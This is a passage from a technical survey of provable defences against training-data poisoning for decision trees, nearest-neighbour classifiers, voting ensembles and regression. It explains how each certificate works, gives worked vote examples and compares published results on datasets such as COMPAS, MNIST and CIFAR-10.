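The time and memory grow quickly with the budget. For label flips in Adult Income, one prediction took 0.6 seconds with a budget of 0.1%, 74 seconds at 0.2% and 810 seconds at 0.4%. At 0.6%, it took almost an hour and a half and 60 gigabytes of memory. Predictions on the other datasets usually took less than a tenth of a second. Adult Income has about 22,100 distinct feature values, each of which adds a possible split, while COMPAS has 53.

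Deeper trees also lower the certification rate. On COMPAS, with flips in 0.1% of the labels, the rate falls from 71.5% at depth 1 to 51.5% at depth 2 and 34.0% at depth 3. On Drug Consumption, it falls from 94.5% to 83.8% to 8.5% over the same depths, although 0.1% of that training set is only about one person.

Meyer and colleagues say this happens because the budget becomes more concentrated further down the tree. If a question splits the examples in half, all the faults may be in either half, so a budget of 0.1% of the training set becomes 0.2% of the group that the input joins, and 0.4% after a second even split. Part of the effect is a real property of trees, whose lower questions rest on few examples. The rest comes from the intervals, which widen at every level.

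To find out how many of the uncertified predictions could actually be changed, they tried 10,000 random sets of label flips and checked the predictions for 100 COMPAS test inputs. Flipping 0.5% of the labels changed the predictions for four inputs. Antidote-P certifies 9.3% of COMPAS predictions at this level of flipping, which leaves about 87% neither certified nor known to be vulnerable. At 3%, the random flips changed 32 predictions, and 68% remained undecided.

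Random flips are a weak attack, so many of the undecided predictions may be vulnerable. The Timber attack of Calzavara and colleagues selects flips far more carefully, but it is designed to lower overall accuracy. A version that targets single predictions could settle more of these cases, because any flips it found that changed a prediction would prove that the prediction is not robust.

### Differences between groups of people

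The certification rates on COMPAS differ sharply by race. Allowing for flips in 0.4% of the labels, Meyer and colleagues certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. The tree's split is also the best one for each group alone, but it separates the labels less cleanly among Black people.

A low certification rate may reflect only a loose calculation, so the random flips are a useful check. Randomly flipping 3% of the labels changed the prediction for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, but for only 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. This is consistent with the certification rates, although the groups were small because there were only 100 test inputs.

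The result also depends on which labels the user suspects. Heavier policing may have led to wrong positive labels for Black people. If only those labels can be wrong, the rates are about 50% for every group at 0.4%, but from 1.1% upwards they are 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people. Alternatively, lighter policing may have led to wrong negative labels for White people. If only those labels can be wrong, the gap almost disappears and Black men have the highest rate. The proof does not show which explanation is right.

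### Other tree learners

Antidote and Antidote-P certify a simple greedy learner that stops at a fixed depth. Many practical learners add other rules, such as pruning branches that do not improve accuracy on validation data. Each rule would need its own interval version before a proof could cover it. Searches of arXiv found no exact certificate for ordinary greedy trees and no much faster successor to these programs.

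Vos and colleagues instead changed the learner. Their method, PrivaTree, adds random noise when it chooses questions and labels leaves, so that the tree satisfies differential privacy. In the simplest version of this condition, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, changing ten examples multiplies the probability by at most e, or about 2.7. If the learner misclassifies an input 5% of the time when trained on clean data, ten changes can raise this to at most 13.6%. Vos and colleagues use the condition to bound expected accuracy under poisoning. This bound is an average over the learner's random choices, so it does not certify the prediction of the particular tree a defender has trained.

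For random forests, a defender can train the trees on separate parts of the data and certify the vote without analysing any single tree. Boosting does not allow this, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Antidote's description of the training data, the pair (T, n), also does not fit boosting. It requires all but n examples to be exactly as observed, but after the first boosted tree, every example has a new target that depends on that tree, so a few inserted examples can slightly shift the targets of all the others. A proof would have to track an interval for every example's target as well as the possible deletions, and these intervals would widen with each tree. The same arXiv searches returned no poisoning certificate for standard boosted trees.

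However, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports measurements for three boosting methods: XGBoost, LightGBM and a standard gradient boosting machine. The gradient boosting machine was accurate and held up well when labels were flipped, while a random forest lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels, up to about 60%. These results cover only the flips in the experiment, and a more carefully chosen set of flips of the same size might do much more damage.

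## Certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are much easier to certify than decision trees. If the defender fixes k in advance, training involves no decisions that poison could influence. Jia, Liu and colleagues showed that the vote among the k neighbours is enough to limit the effect of poisoning, so the defender needs neither random noise nor a new learner.

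### One change, one vote

Suppose k = 9 and an email's nine nearest training examples vote seven to two for spam. An attacker can make the vote six to three by relabelling a spam neighbour or replacing it with a legitimate email right next to the input. No single insertion, deletion, flip or modification can change more than one of the nine votes, so each narrows the gap by at most two. After two changes the vote is at worst five to four for spam, but a third can make it four to five, so the certified radius is 2.

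In general, let a be the winning label and b the runner-up, with s_a and s_b votes. Jia and colleagues prove that the prediction withstands every attack with a poisoning size (which counts a deletion paired with an insertion as one change) of up to

⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if a wins a tie against b and 0 if it loses. With a gap of five, the radius is 2 either way. The tie term matters only when the gap is even. If nine neighbours split six, two and one among three labels, the gap is four, and the radius is 2 if the leading label wins ties and 1 if it loses them.

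The proof requires a fixed rule for ties. If the classifier broke ties between labels at random, a prediction could change without any attack. Ties in distance, which are common in tables whose columns take few distinct values, can do more harm. Suppose 20 training examples are equally close to the input, and the classifier picks nine of them by shuffling the whole training set. Inserting one example changes the shuffle and may replace all nine voters. Jia and colleagues therefore rank the examples so that nothing the attacker adds can change the order of any two clean examples. One option is to compute a cryptographic hash of each example's features and label, and to prefer the larger hash. An attacker could search for an example with a large hash, but would still gain only one vote from it.

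### Flips, insertions and deletions

The formula is exact for label flips and modifications, because the attacker can always turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. It can underestimate robustness if the attacker can only insert or only delete examples.

An inserted example pushes out the farthest neighbour, whatever that neighbour's label. If the two legitimate emails are the farthest of the nine, the first two insertions replace legitimate votes with legitimate votes, so the vote stays at seven to two. The next two make it six to three, then five to four, and the fifth changes the prediction. If the two legitimate emails are the closest, every insertion removes a spam vote, and the third changes the prediction.

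When an attacker deletes a neighbour, the next nearest example replaces it, and the defender knows that example's label. Suppose the next 20 examples are all spam and the ones after them are legitimate. Each time the attacker deletes a spam neighbour, another spam email takes its place, so the vote is still seven to two after 20 deletions. After two more it is five to four, and the 23rd deletion changes the prediction. The formula certifies only two deletions here because it covers the worst case, in which every replacement has the runner-up's label. To check exactly whether the prediction withstands n deletions, the defender takes the k + n nearest examples, removes n that have the winning label, and counts the votes of the rest.

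If the classifier instead uses every example within a fixed radius, an insertion pushes no other example out and a deletion brings no other example in. Each therefore changes the gap by only one, as in the tree leaf with seven white and two black examples. The table shows how many changes a vote of seven to two can withstand if a tie counts as a failure. The "favourable order" is the one just described for insertions or deletions.

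| Kind of change | k nearest, worst order | k nearest, favourable order | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifications | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Insertions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Deletions | 2 | 22 | 4 |

When every training example within a fixed radius votes, the order of the neighbours does not matter, but the number of votes depends on how many examples lie near the input. An input in a dense region may receive thousands of votes, but if only one training example is nearby, a single change to the training set can alter the prediction.

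### Several test inputs under one attack

A fixed radius also allows a collective certificate, through a method Jia and colleagues call joint certification. They group inputs that have different predicted labels. Each training example has only one label, so it can vote for the predicted label of only one input in the group, and an attacker who deletes it weakens only that prediction.

Suppose three correctly classified inputs have different predicted labels and vote gaps of 18, 17 and 16, ties go against all three, and the attacker can modify ten examples. Certified separately, the inputs have radii of 8, 8 and 7, so none is certified against ten modifications. Ten modifications amount to ten insertions and ten deletions. The proof assumes the worst case, in which each insertion adds a vote for the runner-up at all three inputs, leaving gaps of 8, 7 and 6. The attacker must close these gaps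 by deleting winning votes, and each deletion counts at only one input because the predicted labels differ. Changing even the two weakest predictions takes 7 + 6 = 13 deletions, but the attacker has only ten, so at least two of the three predictions stay correct.

This argument fails for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, because each inserted example that becomes a neighbour also pushes out an old one. If the ten inserted examples are close enough to all three inputs, they can take ten votes from each winning class and add ten to each runner-up, which narrows every gap by 20 and changes all three predictions. An exact collective certificate for this classifier would also be hard to compute, given the NP-hardness result of Vartanian and colleagues.

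The bound depends on how the defender groups the inputs. Each group can hold at most one input per label, so an input that could not be certified in any group would waste a place. Jia and colleagues exclude such inputs and those already certified individually, then build each group from the inputs with the largest remaining gaps. The bound is still conservative because it counts every insertion against the whole group, even if the inputs are far apart or have different runners-up.

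### Comparison with voting ensembles

Jia and colleagues compared both nearest-neighbour classifiers with two kinds of ensemble: bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data, and Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble, which trains each model on a separate part. They described each image by the directions of its edges (HOG features), set k to 5,000, and adjusted the other methods so that all had similar accuracy without poisoning. With 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images poisoned, the fixed-radius classifier's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than the partition ensemble's.

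They give two reasons. The first is joint certification, and the second is that a modified example corrupts only one voter in a nearest-neighbour vote. It corrupts two in a partition ensemble (the model that loses the old example and the one that gains the new one) and possibly many in bagging.

At 1,000 modifications, the fixed-radius classifier's certified accuracy was 40.8% and bagging's was about 18%. Much of this lead comes from joint certification, which added 15.1 points to the fixed-radius classifier's score, whereas both ensembles had only pointwise certificates. With pointwise certificates for all three, the lead over bagging would have been about 8 points. The partition ensemble had 2,500 models, so even a unanimous vote could withstand only about 625 modifications, and its certified accuracy at 1,000 must have been zero.

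The nearest-neighbour classifiers also beat both ensembles on CIFAR-10. The partition ensemble had 500 models and could withstand at most about 125 modifications, so it could not certify any predictions against 500 modifications. Certified accuracy was about the same when the test images contained a backdoor trigger, a white square in the corner, because the square did not change how a clean classifier labelled them.

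These results required a very large k. A vote among k neighbours can withstand at most about k/2 modifications, so k must be at least 2,000 to withstand 1,000. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so even with 5,000 neighbours, nearly all can show the correct digit. A table with a few hundred rows is too small for such a k. Jia and colleagues found that smaller values of k or r gave better accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the amount of poisoning grew.

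### Features the attacker could reach

With better features, large neighbourhoods contain fewer examples from other classes. Jia and colleagues replaced the HOG features on CIFAR-10 with features from CLIP, a neural network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. This raised the k-nearest-neighbour classifier's certified accuracy against 500 poisoned training images by 43.0 percentage points.

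However, the certificate holds only if the features, and so the distances, are fixed. If a neural network computes the features, a single poisoned example in that network's training data could shift the features of every image and replace all k voting neighbours at once. The certificate does not cover this attack because it covers only changes to the labelled training set. Jia and colleagues left pretrained networks out of their main comparison for this reason, and their CLIP result assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's training data, which is hard to check for 400 million pairs. HOG features avoid the problem because a fixed formula computes them from each image alone.

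Ordinary preprocessing can break the certificate in the same way. Suppose a lender uses the smallest and largest values in the training set to scale age and income between 0 and 1. If incomes go up to 100,000, inserting one record with an income of 10 million shrinks the income differences between the other records to a hundredth of their former size. Age then largely decides which examples are nearest, and all nine voters may change. The lender can prevent this by choosing the scaling limits in advance or taking them from trusted data.

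### When the training data choose k

Most users also choose k from the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the learner divides the training set into ten groups and predicts the labels in each group from the other nine. It does this for every candidate k and keeps the k with the lowest error. Poisoned data can therefore change a prediction indirectly, by changing k (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*).

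Suppose the three training examples nearest to an email are two spam and one legitimate, and the next two are legitimate. The prediction is spam if k = 3 and legitimate if k = 5. If k = 3 led to 40 mistakes in cross-validation and k = 5 led to 41, a few poisoned examples could change which k is chosen. These examples do not have to be near the email, and the new k changes the prediction for every input on which the two values disagree. Jia and colleagues' formula is correct if the defender chooses k without using the suspect data, but it does not cover a k tuned on that data.

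Li and colleagues use the same perturbation set as Drews and colleagues did for trees, so their certificates protect against up to n inserted examples but not against flipped labels or withheld records. The method first finds every k that cross-validation might have chosen if up to n examples were deleted from the training set. For each candidate k and each held-out example, it checks whether the deletions could turn a correct prediction into a mistake, by removing neighbours with the correct label, or a mistake into a correct prediction, by removing neighbours with other labels. This gives a range for the number of mistakes at each k.

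For example, the ranges might be as follows.

| k | Fewest mistakes | Most mistakes | Could be the best k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90 | No |
| 3 | 35 | 55 | Yes |
| 5 | 38 | 60 | Yes |
| 7 | 50 | 75 | Yes |
| 9 | 58 | 85 | No |

Since k = 3 never leads to more than 55 mistakes, the method can rule out k = 1 and k = 9. The second step takes each remaining k and counts the votes among the k + n nearest examples after removing n with the winning label. If the same label wins for k = 3, 5 and 7, the method certifies the prediction. The method is sound but not exact. Its ranges are too wide because they allow a separate set of n deletions for each held-out example, although the attacker has only one budget for all of them.

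On Iris, with up to two inserted examples, the method took about a second, compared with 4,770 seconds for a program that retrained on every possible clean set. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.3%, measured against that program's answers.

### Searching for actual violations

In 2023, Li and colleagues used systematic testing to resolve most of the predictions that this method leaves undecided. Their approach first tries a quick certificate, then searches for deletions that change the prediction.

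The quick certificate skips cross-validation and requires the same label to win for every candidate k, from 1 to a tenth of the training set size. The test is strict because, with k = 1, n deletions could leave any one of the n + 1 nearest examples as the nearest neighbour, so all n + 1 must have the same label. On MNIST with n = 180, 75% of test images still passed, although each needed its 181 nearest training images to have the same label.

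If a prediction fails the test, the program works out, for each k, the smallest number of nearby examples an attacker would have to delete to change the vote. It can then ignore every set that deletes fewer of them. For each remaining set, it redoes the cross-validation and the prediction, rechecking only the held-out examples that lost a neighbour and whose predictions could have changed. If the prediction changes, it is not robust, and the program reports the deleted examples as proof. If no set changes the prediction, the program certifies it. If half an hour passes first, the prediction remains undecided.

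On Iris with two possible insertions, this gave the same verdicts as trying every clean set, with 14 predictions robust and one vulnerable. It took an average of 5 seconds per input, compared with 3,086 seconds for trying every set. For the larger tests, Li and colleagues inserted randomly altered copies of real examples into each training set, up to the budget n. HAR contains recordings of human activity, and Letter uses 16 features to describe each image of one of the 26 letters. The figures are percentages of test inputs.

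| Dataset | Training examples | n | Certified | Shown vulnerable | Undecided | Undecided, 2022 method | Undecided, fixed-k formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 86.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 100 |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 19.4 | 100 |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 38.1 |
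| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 90.0 |

The search rarely produced new certificates. On every dataset except Iris, the 2022 method had already certified almost the same share of predictions. On CIFAR-10, for example, both methods certified 36%. The 2023 method contributed proof that nearly all the remaining predictions were vulnerable, which showed that the older method had missed very little. It was also slower, averaging 558 seconds per input on CIFAR-10, compared with about one second for the older method.

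The last column understates the strength of Jia and colleagues' formula for two reasons. The formula covers modifications as well as deletions, so it certifies against a stronger attacker than the other two methods do. It also cannot certify 97 changes on HAR unless k is at least 194, however pure the neighbourhood is. But if the learner tuned k on the observed data, even the predictions the formula appears to certify have no guarantee.

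The rate on Letter is low because there are about 730 training examples per letter, so 190 deletions can remove a quarter of a class. A vulnerable prediction is not evidence of an attack, since the examples whose deletion changes it may all be genuine.

### Wrong labels and fairness

Neither method covers flipped labels. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) does, assuming that past prejudice, not an attacker, may have corrupted up to n training labels. It requires the prediction to stay the same whichever labels were wrong, and also if the person's protected attributes, such as race or gender, change and the other numerical features move by up to a small amount ε.

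Changing the input changes its distances from the training examples, whereas flipping labels does not. If an input has a single feature equal to 10 and ε is 0.5, its distance from a training example at 12 can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and from one at 10.3 anything from 0 to 0.8. With several features, Li and colleagues combine the smallest and largest differences in each feature to get the range of possible distances. They use these ranges to list every example that might be among the k nearest, then check whether n flips could change the vote. They repeat this for every k that cross-validation might have chosen on the corrected labels.

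They report certifying many predictions on six datasets from fairness research. The decision-tree method of Meyer and colleagues lets a user specify which labels might be wrong, such as negative ones given to women. The nearest-neighbour method allows any n labels to be wrong, so a user with a narrower suspicion has to prove robustness to errors they don't suspect and may get fewer certificates.

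## Certificates from voting over separately trained models

In a nearest-neighbour vote, one changed training example can corrupt only one voter. Levine and Feizi extend this property to any learner by training each voting model on a separate part of the data. The proof does not depend on how the models work, so it applies to SVMs, pruned trees and boosted trees, as long as all scaling and tuning is done separately within each part.

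### One part, one vote

The defender splits the training set into parts using a hash, a fixed formula that turns each example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels total 7,137 goes to part 37. The defender then trains one model on each part and predicts the label that gets the most votes.

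The part to which an example is assigned must depend only on that example. Assigning examples by hash meets this requirement, so an insertion or deletion changes one part and leaves the other 49 models unchanged. If the defender instead sorted the training set and cut it into 50 equal blocks, inserting one example at the top could push another across every boundary and change all 50 blocks. Each model must also depend only on its own part, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and sort the examples within each part before training. They also had to correct borrowed code that normalised every image with constants computed from the whole training set.

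Suppose the 50 models vote 33 to 17. In the worst case, each insertion or deletion switches one model's vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two, so eight changes produce a tie. The certified radius is therefore 8 if ties favour the winner and 7 otherwise. The general formula is the same as for a vote among k nearest neighbours, with models in place of neighbours. With more than two labels, the defender takes the smallest radius over all rivals.

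Unlike the nearest-neighbour radius, this radius is a symmetric difference, which counts insertions and deletions separately. A modification counts as two changes because it can remove an example from one part and put its replacement in another. The vote of 33 to 17 therefore withstands only four modifications, or three if ties go against the winner.

A thousand poisoned examples in one part can change only one vote, so an attacker does more damage by spreading them across the parts whose models vote for the winner. An attacker who knows the hash can choose which part an example lands in by adjusting a few pixels. The proof already allows for this, so the hash does not have to be secret.

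The radius cannot exceed half the number of parts. To withstand the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which added 101 emails to 10,000, a defender would need at least 202 models, each trained on about 50 emails.

### Label flips and the hash

The pixel-sum hash does not use labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and affects only one model. The vote of 33 to 17 therefore withstands eight label flips if ties favour the winner. If the hash also added the label, 0 or 1, to the pixel total, flipping the label of the image above from 0 to 1 would move it from part 37 to part 38. The models trained on those two parts might both change their votes, so the proof would cover only four flips.

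Levine and Feizi's general defence on MNIST withstands 509 label flips, because its pixel-sum hash ignores labels. Their defence designed for label flips withstands 645, about a quarter more. Comparing it with the 254 flips that the general defence withstands with an arbitrary hash would overstate the advantage as a factor of two and a half.

The specialised version can also sort the images and divide them evenly among the parts, because label flips do not change the order. With 3,000 parts, this raised the median radius from 606 label flips to 645. Hashing leaves some parts with unusually few examples, and the models trained on those parts lose more accuracy than the models trained on larger parts gain.

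### What smaller parts cost

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the limit on the certified radius but leaves each model with less data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median radius is the attack budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. This budget is measured in symmetric difference for the general defence and in label flips for the label-flip version.

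| Dataset and defence | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, general | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST, general | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |
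| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 250 | 200 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |

In the general defence on CIFAR-10, the voters are neural networks that learn from raw pixels. Increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 raises the limit on the radius from 25 to 125, but the networks become so inaccurate that the median radius falls. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time even without poison, so there is no median radius.

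In the label-flip version, the voters are linear classifiers trained on features that a neural network learned from all the images without their labels. These classifiers still work when each is trained on 50 examples, so the median radius stays close to the limit. This defence therefore suits learners that need little data.

Levine and Feizi took this to the extreme on MNIST-1-7 by giving each of 13,007 models a single label. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each model then gives a test image the label of its one training image if both are in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote therefore picks the pairing of clusters and digits that most training labels support. It was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction withstood 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues certified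 at most 63.8% of the test images against 2,000 flips. The method works because the clusters happen to match the digits, and few real tables would have clusters that match their labels this well.

The limit on the radius is more of a problem for small tabular datasets. The largest ensemble that Anisetti and colleagues trained on disjoint parts had 21 forests, and even a unanimous vote among them certifies robustness to only ten flips.

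### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Bagging, the older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on a random sample drawn with replacement. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) prove a certificate for bagging that also works with any learner. Let n be the size of the training set, s the size of each sample, and p_a and p_b the probabilities that a model trained on a random sample predicts the winning class and the runner-up.

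Suppose the attacker modifies r examples. A random sample misses all of them with probability

q = (1 − r/n)^s.

Samples that miss them are equally likely before and after the attack and lead to the same models. Only the remaining share, 1 − q, can change, so p_a falls by at most 1 − q and p_b rises by at most 1 − q. The prediction is safe if

p_a − p_b > 2(1 − q).

For insertions, let q = (n/(n + r))^s be the chance that a sample from the enlarged set misses every new example. In the worst case, the winner's share is q·p_a and the runner-up's is q·p_b + 1 − q, so the prediction is safe if q(1 + p_a − p_b) > 1. Deletions add no new samples, so a gap above 1 − (1 − r/n)^s is enough. Jia and colleagues prove that these radii are the largest possible without further assumptions about the learner.

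This argument guarantees almost nothing for an ordinary random forest. Each tree usually trains on a sample as large as the training set, drawn with replacement. About 63% of such samples contain any given example, so modifying one example could change about 63% of the votes, enough to overturn a unanimous prediction. To obtain a useful certificate, the defender has to train each tree on a small sample. Levine and Feizi note that the usual advice for accuracy is instead to use samples of half the data.

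The certificate is probabilistic because the defender can only estimate p_a and p_b. The votes of perhaps 1,000 models give a lower limit for p_a and an upper limit for p_b that hold with high confidence. If the limits overlap, the method abstains. Jia and colleagues split a 0.1% chance of error across all 10,000 test images, so the chance that even one certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%.

The table assumes 10,000 training examples with two labels, samples of 30, and a winner with 80% of the vote. It compares the certified radii from sampling with those from splitting the data into 333 separate parts of about 30 examples each, whose models vote 266 to 67. The middle column assumes that 800 of 1,000 sampled models voted for the winner and allows the same chance of error as Jia and colleagues.

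| Kind of change | Bagging, true shares known | Bagging, 1,000 sampled models (approximate) | 333 separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 118 | 85 | 99, if the hash ignores labels |
| Modifications | 118 | 85 | 49 |
| Insertions | 157 | 125 | 99 |
| Deletions | 300 | 199 | 99 |

Bagging does well here because an attacker cannot choose which samples a poisoned example enters, whereas an attacker who knows the hash can make every change affect a model that votes for the winner. Having to estimate the vote shares removes part of bagging's advantage, and all of it for label flips. Levine and Feizi's ensemble certified more CIFAR-10 images against ten insertions than bagging did, probably in part because its networks trained on 1,000 images each, compared with 500 in the default setting of Jia and colleagues.

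The radius is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size. With samples of 300 in the same example, bagging would withstand 11 modifications instead of 118. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 changes of any kind, using 1,000 neural networks, each trained on a sample of 100 images.

### One attack on many predictions

A collective certificate, which assumes that the same attack applies to all the inputs, can also be stronger for an ensemble. Suppose three models vote on three inputs, and a different model votes against the correct label on each input. Every vote is two to one, so corrupting one model can change any single prediction, and a pointwise certificate covers none of them. However, corrupting a model cannot change the prediction on the input it already gets wrong, so it changes at most two predictions and at least one of the three stays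 correct.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that one attack could change in a bagging ensemble. They write the attacker's problem as a linear program with 0-or-1 variables. The program must account for overlap, since one poisoned example can be in several models' training samples.

Chance overlaps between training samples can make an ensemble fragile. If 50 models each draw 200 examples from 10,000, an example appears in one sample on average, but a few appear in six or more. An attacker who modifies two of those could corrupt 12 models, more than enough to overturn a vote of 33 to 17. The certificate of Jia and colleagues avoids this case because it concerns the average over all possible samples, not the particular 50 that the defender drew.

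Chen and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the poisoning budget that ordinary bagging can tolerate. Their alternative, hash bagging, chooses the training samples with a hash, which controls how many models train on any one example. They report that this makes bagging more robust with almost no drawbacks.

### Overlapping parts and second rounds

Finite aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, also lets each example reach several models, but in a fixed pattern. It replaces k parts with k·d smaller ones and trains k·d models on d small parts each. Each model sees as much data as before, on average, and each example still reaches one model in k. The certificates improve because the d models sharing an example seldom all support the winner, so changing one example usually takes fewer than d votes from it. For example, with k = 50 and d = 16, the 800 models might vote 528 to 272,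 the same proportions as 33 to 17. If no small part reaches more than 14 models that support the winner, one change narrows the gap of 256 by at most 28. The prediction then withstands nine changes instead of eight. On three image datasets, the share of certified predictions rose by up to 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points, but the method requires training d times as many models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both partition methods are optimal up to a constant factor, given the most data-efficient learner.

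*Run-Off Election* changes only how the votes are counted. The two labels with the most votes go to a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to A, 16 to B and 14 to C. An ordinary count certifies A against at most two changes, since two can bring A and B level at 18. In a second round, the 14 models that preferred C must choose between A and B. If 12 choose A, it wins by 32 to 18. Suppose A would beat C by the same margin. The attack that needs the fewest changes is then to push A out of the first round, which requires both B and C to overtake it. Three changes leave A with 17 votes and B and C with 33 between them, so at least one is still behind A. The radius is therefore 3. The method needs models that score every label, and with only two labels the second round just repeats the first.

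### Splitting the columns

A defender can also divide the features among the models. In later work, Hammoudeh and Lowd train each model on all the examples but only on its own block of columns. Some of the models are boosted trees. An attacker who corrupts one column, even in every row, affects only one model. For example, suppose 20 models, each trained on five columns, vote 14 to 6. Corrupting a column narrows the gap of eight by at most two, so the prediction withstands four corrupted columns if ties favour the original winner and three otherwise.

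This suits a table whose columns come from different suppliers or sensors, one of which may be compromised. It also gives boosted trees a certificate without reducing the number of rows they train on. But an inserted row or a flipped label affects every model, so the dictionary attack would defeat it.

Splitting the columns also protects against corrupted test features, because each one affects only the model that uses it. Voting over models trained on different parts of the training set lacks this protection. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such a vote stops a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on a model trained without poison. However, splitting the columns prevents any tree from combining features from different blocks, which will reduce accuracy most where the label depends on such combinations.

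### When one flip does not ruin a model

All the proofs for models trained on parts or samples of the training set assume that a single poisoned example can make a model predict anything. Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that this is far too pessimistic for a model trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, because changing its vote may take dozens of label flips. Their method, EnsembleCert, first finds how many flips it would take to make each model predict each label, then computes the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote.

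Suppose again that 50 models vote 33 to 17 and ties favour the winner. The attacker has to change the votes of nine models. If each needs one flip, the radius is 8, as before. If each of the 33 needs at least three, the attacker needs at least 27 flips and the radius is at least 26. With two labels, the defender sorts these models by the number of flips each needs and adds up the nine smallest numbers.

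With more than two labels, changing a model's vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two, while changing it to a third label narrows the gap by one. If the first change takes seven flips and the second takes three, the attacker may prefer to switch two models to third labels. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different weights and values into a limited space. This version can be solved in time proportional to the square of the number of models. The calculation only has to consider a rival overtaking the original winner, because if some other label ends up in front, that label needed no more flips to overtake the winner than the rival did.

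Mohgaonkar and colleagues use ScaLabelCert, their fast certificate for SVMs with a small C and for kernel regression, to calculate how many label flips are needed to change each model's prediction. With more than two labels, finding the exact number of flips needed to make a model predict a particular label is NP-hard, so they compute lower and upper bounds. The lower bound keeps the ensemble's certificate sound, and the two bounds were nearly the same in their tests.

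An ensemble of ten kernel regression models with a strong penalty on large weights had a median certificate of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, while a proof that counts each touched model as lost could certify at most five. With 1,000 models of the same kind, the median fell to 173. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. Smoothed linear classifiers also gained substantially when the number of parts was small.

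The improvement depends on the models being hard to change. When the penalty was weak or the parts were very small, one or a few flips could change a model's vote, and EnsembleCert certified little more than the older proof. The results also do not show that a few large parts are always better than many small ones. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 linear classifiers, which used features of the same kind, reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, well above 219.

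Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data often had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same learner. On MNIST-1-7, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's was zero. A single SVM with a small C certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against 1,000 label flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's label-flip ensemble certified none beyond 500.

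Splitting the training data can make a learner easier to attack, even though it makes it possible to prove robustness without knowing anything about the learner. Suppose a learner predicts the majority label among 1,000 training examples, all of them positive. An attacker has to flip 501 labels to change the prediction. If the defender splits the examples into ten equal parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs only 51 flips in each of six parts, or 306 in total.

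EnsembleCert currently covers only label flips. On CIFAR-10, certifying one prediction took about five seconds with the training data split into 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500. Any certificate that gives a yes or no for a fixed number of flips can be used to find how many flips a model can be proved to withstand, because the defender can raise the number until the proof fails. An ensemble of decision trees could in principle use Antidote-P in this way, and each tree would have a much smaller training set to analyse.

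## Certificates for linear regression and other regressors

Most of the certificates so far prove that a predicted label stays the same. A regression model predicts a number, and almost any change to the training data changes that number slightly. A regression certificate therefore has to prove that the prediction stays within a stated range, or that a conclusion drawn from the model, such as the sign of a coefficient, stays the same.

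### Wrong labels in least squares

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σᵢ vᵢyᵢ, and the weights depend only on the features. If at most m labels are wrong, each by at most d, correcting them can move the prediction by at most

d × (the sum of the m largest |vᵢ|).

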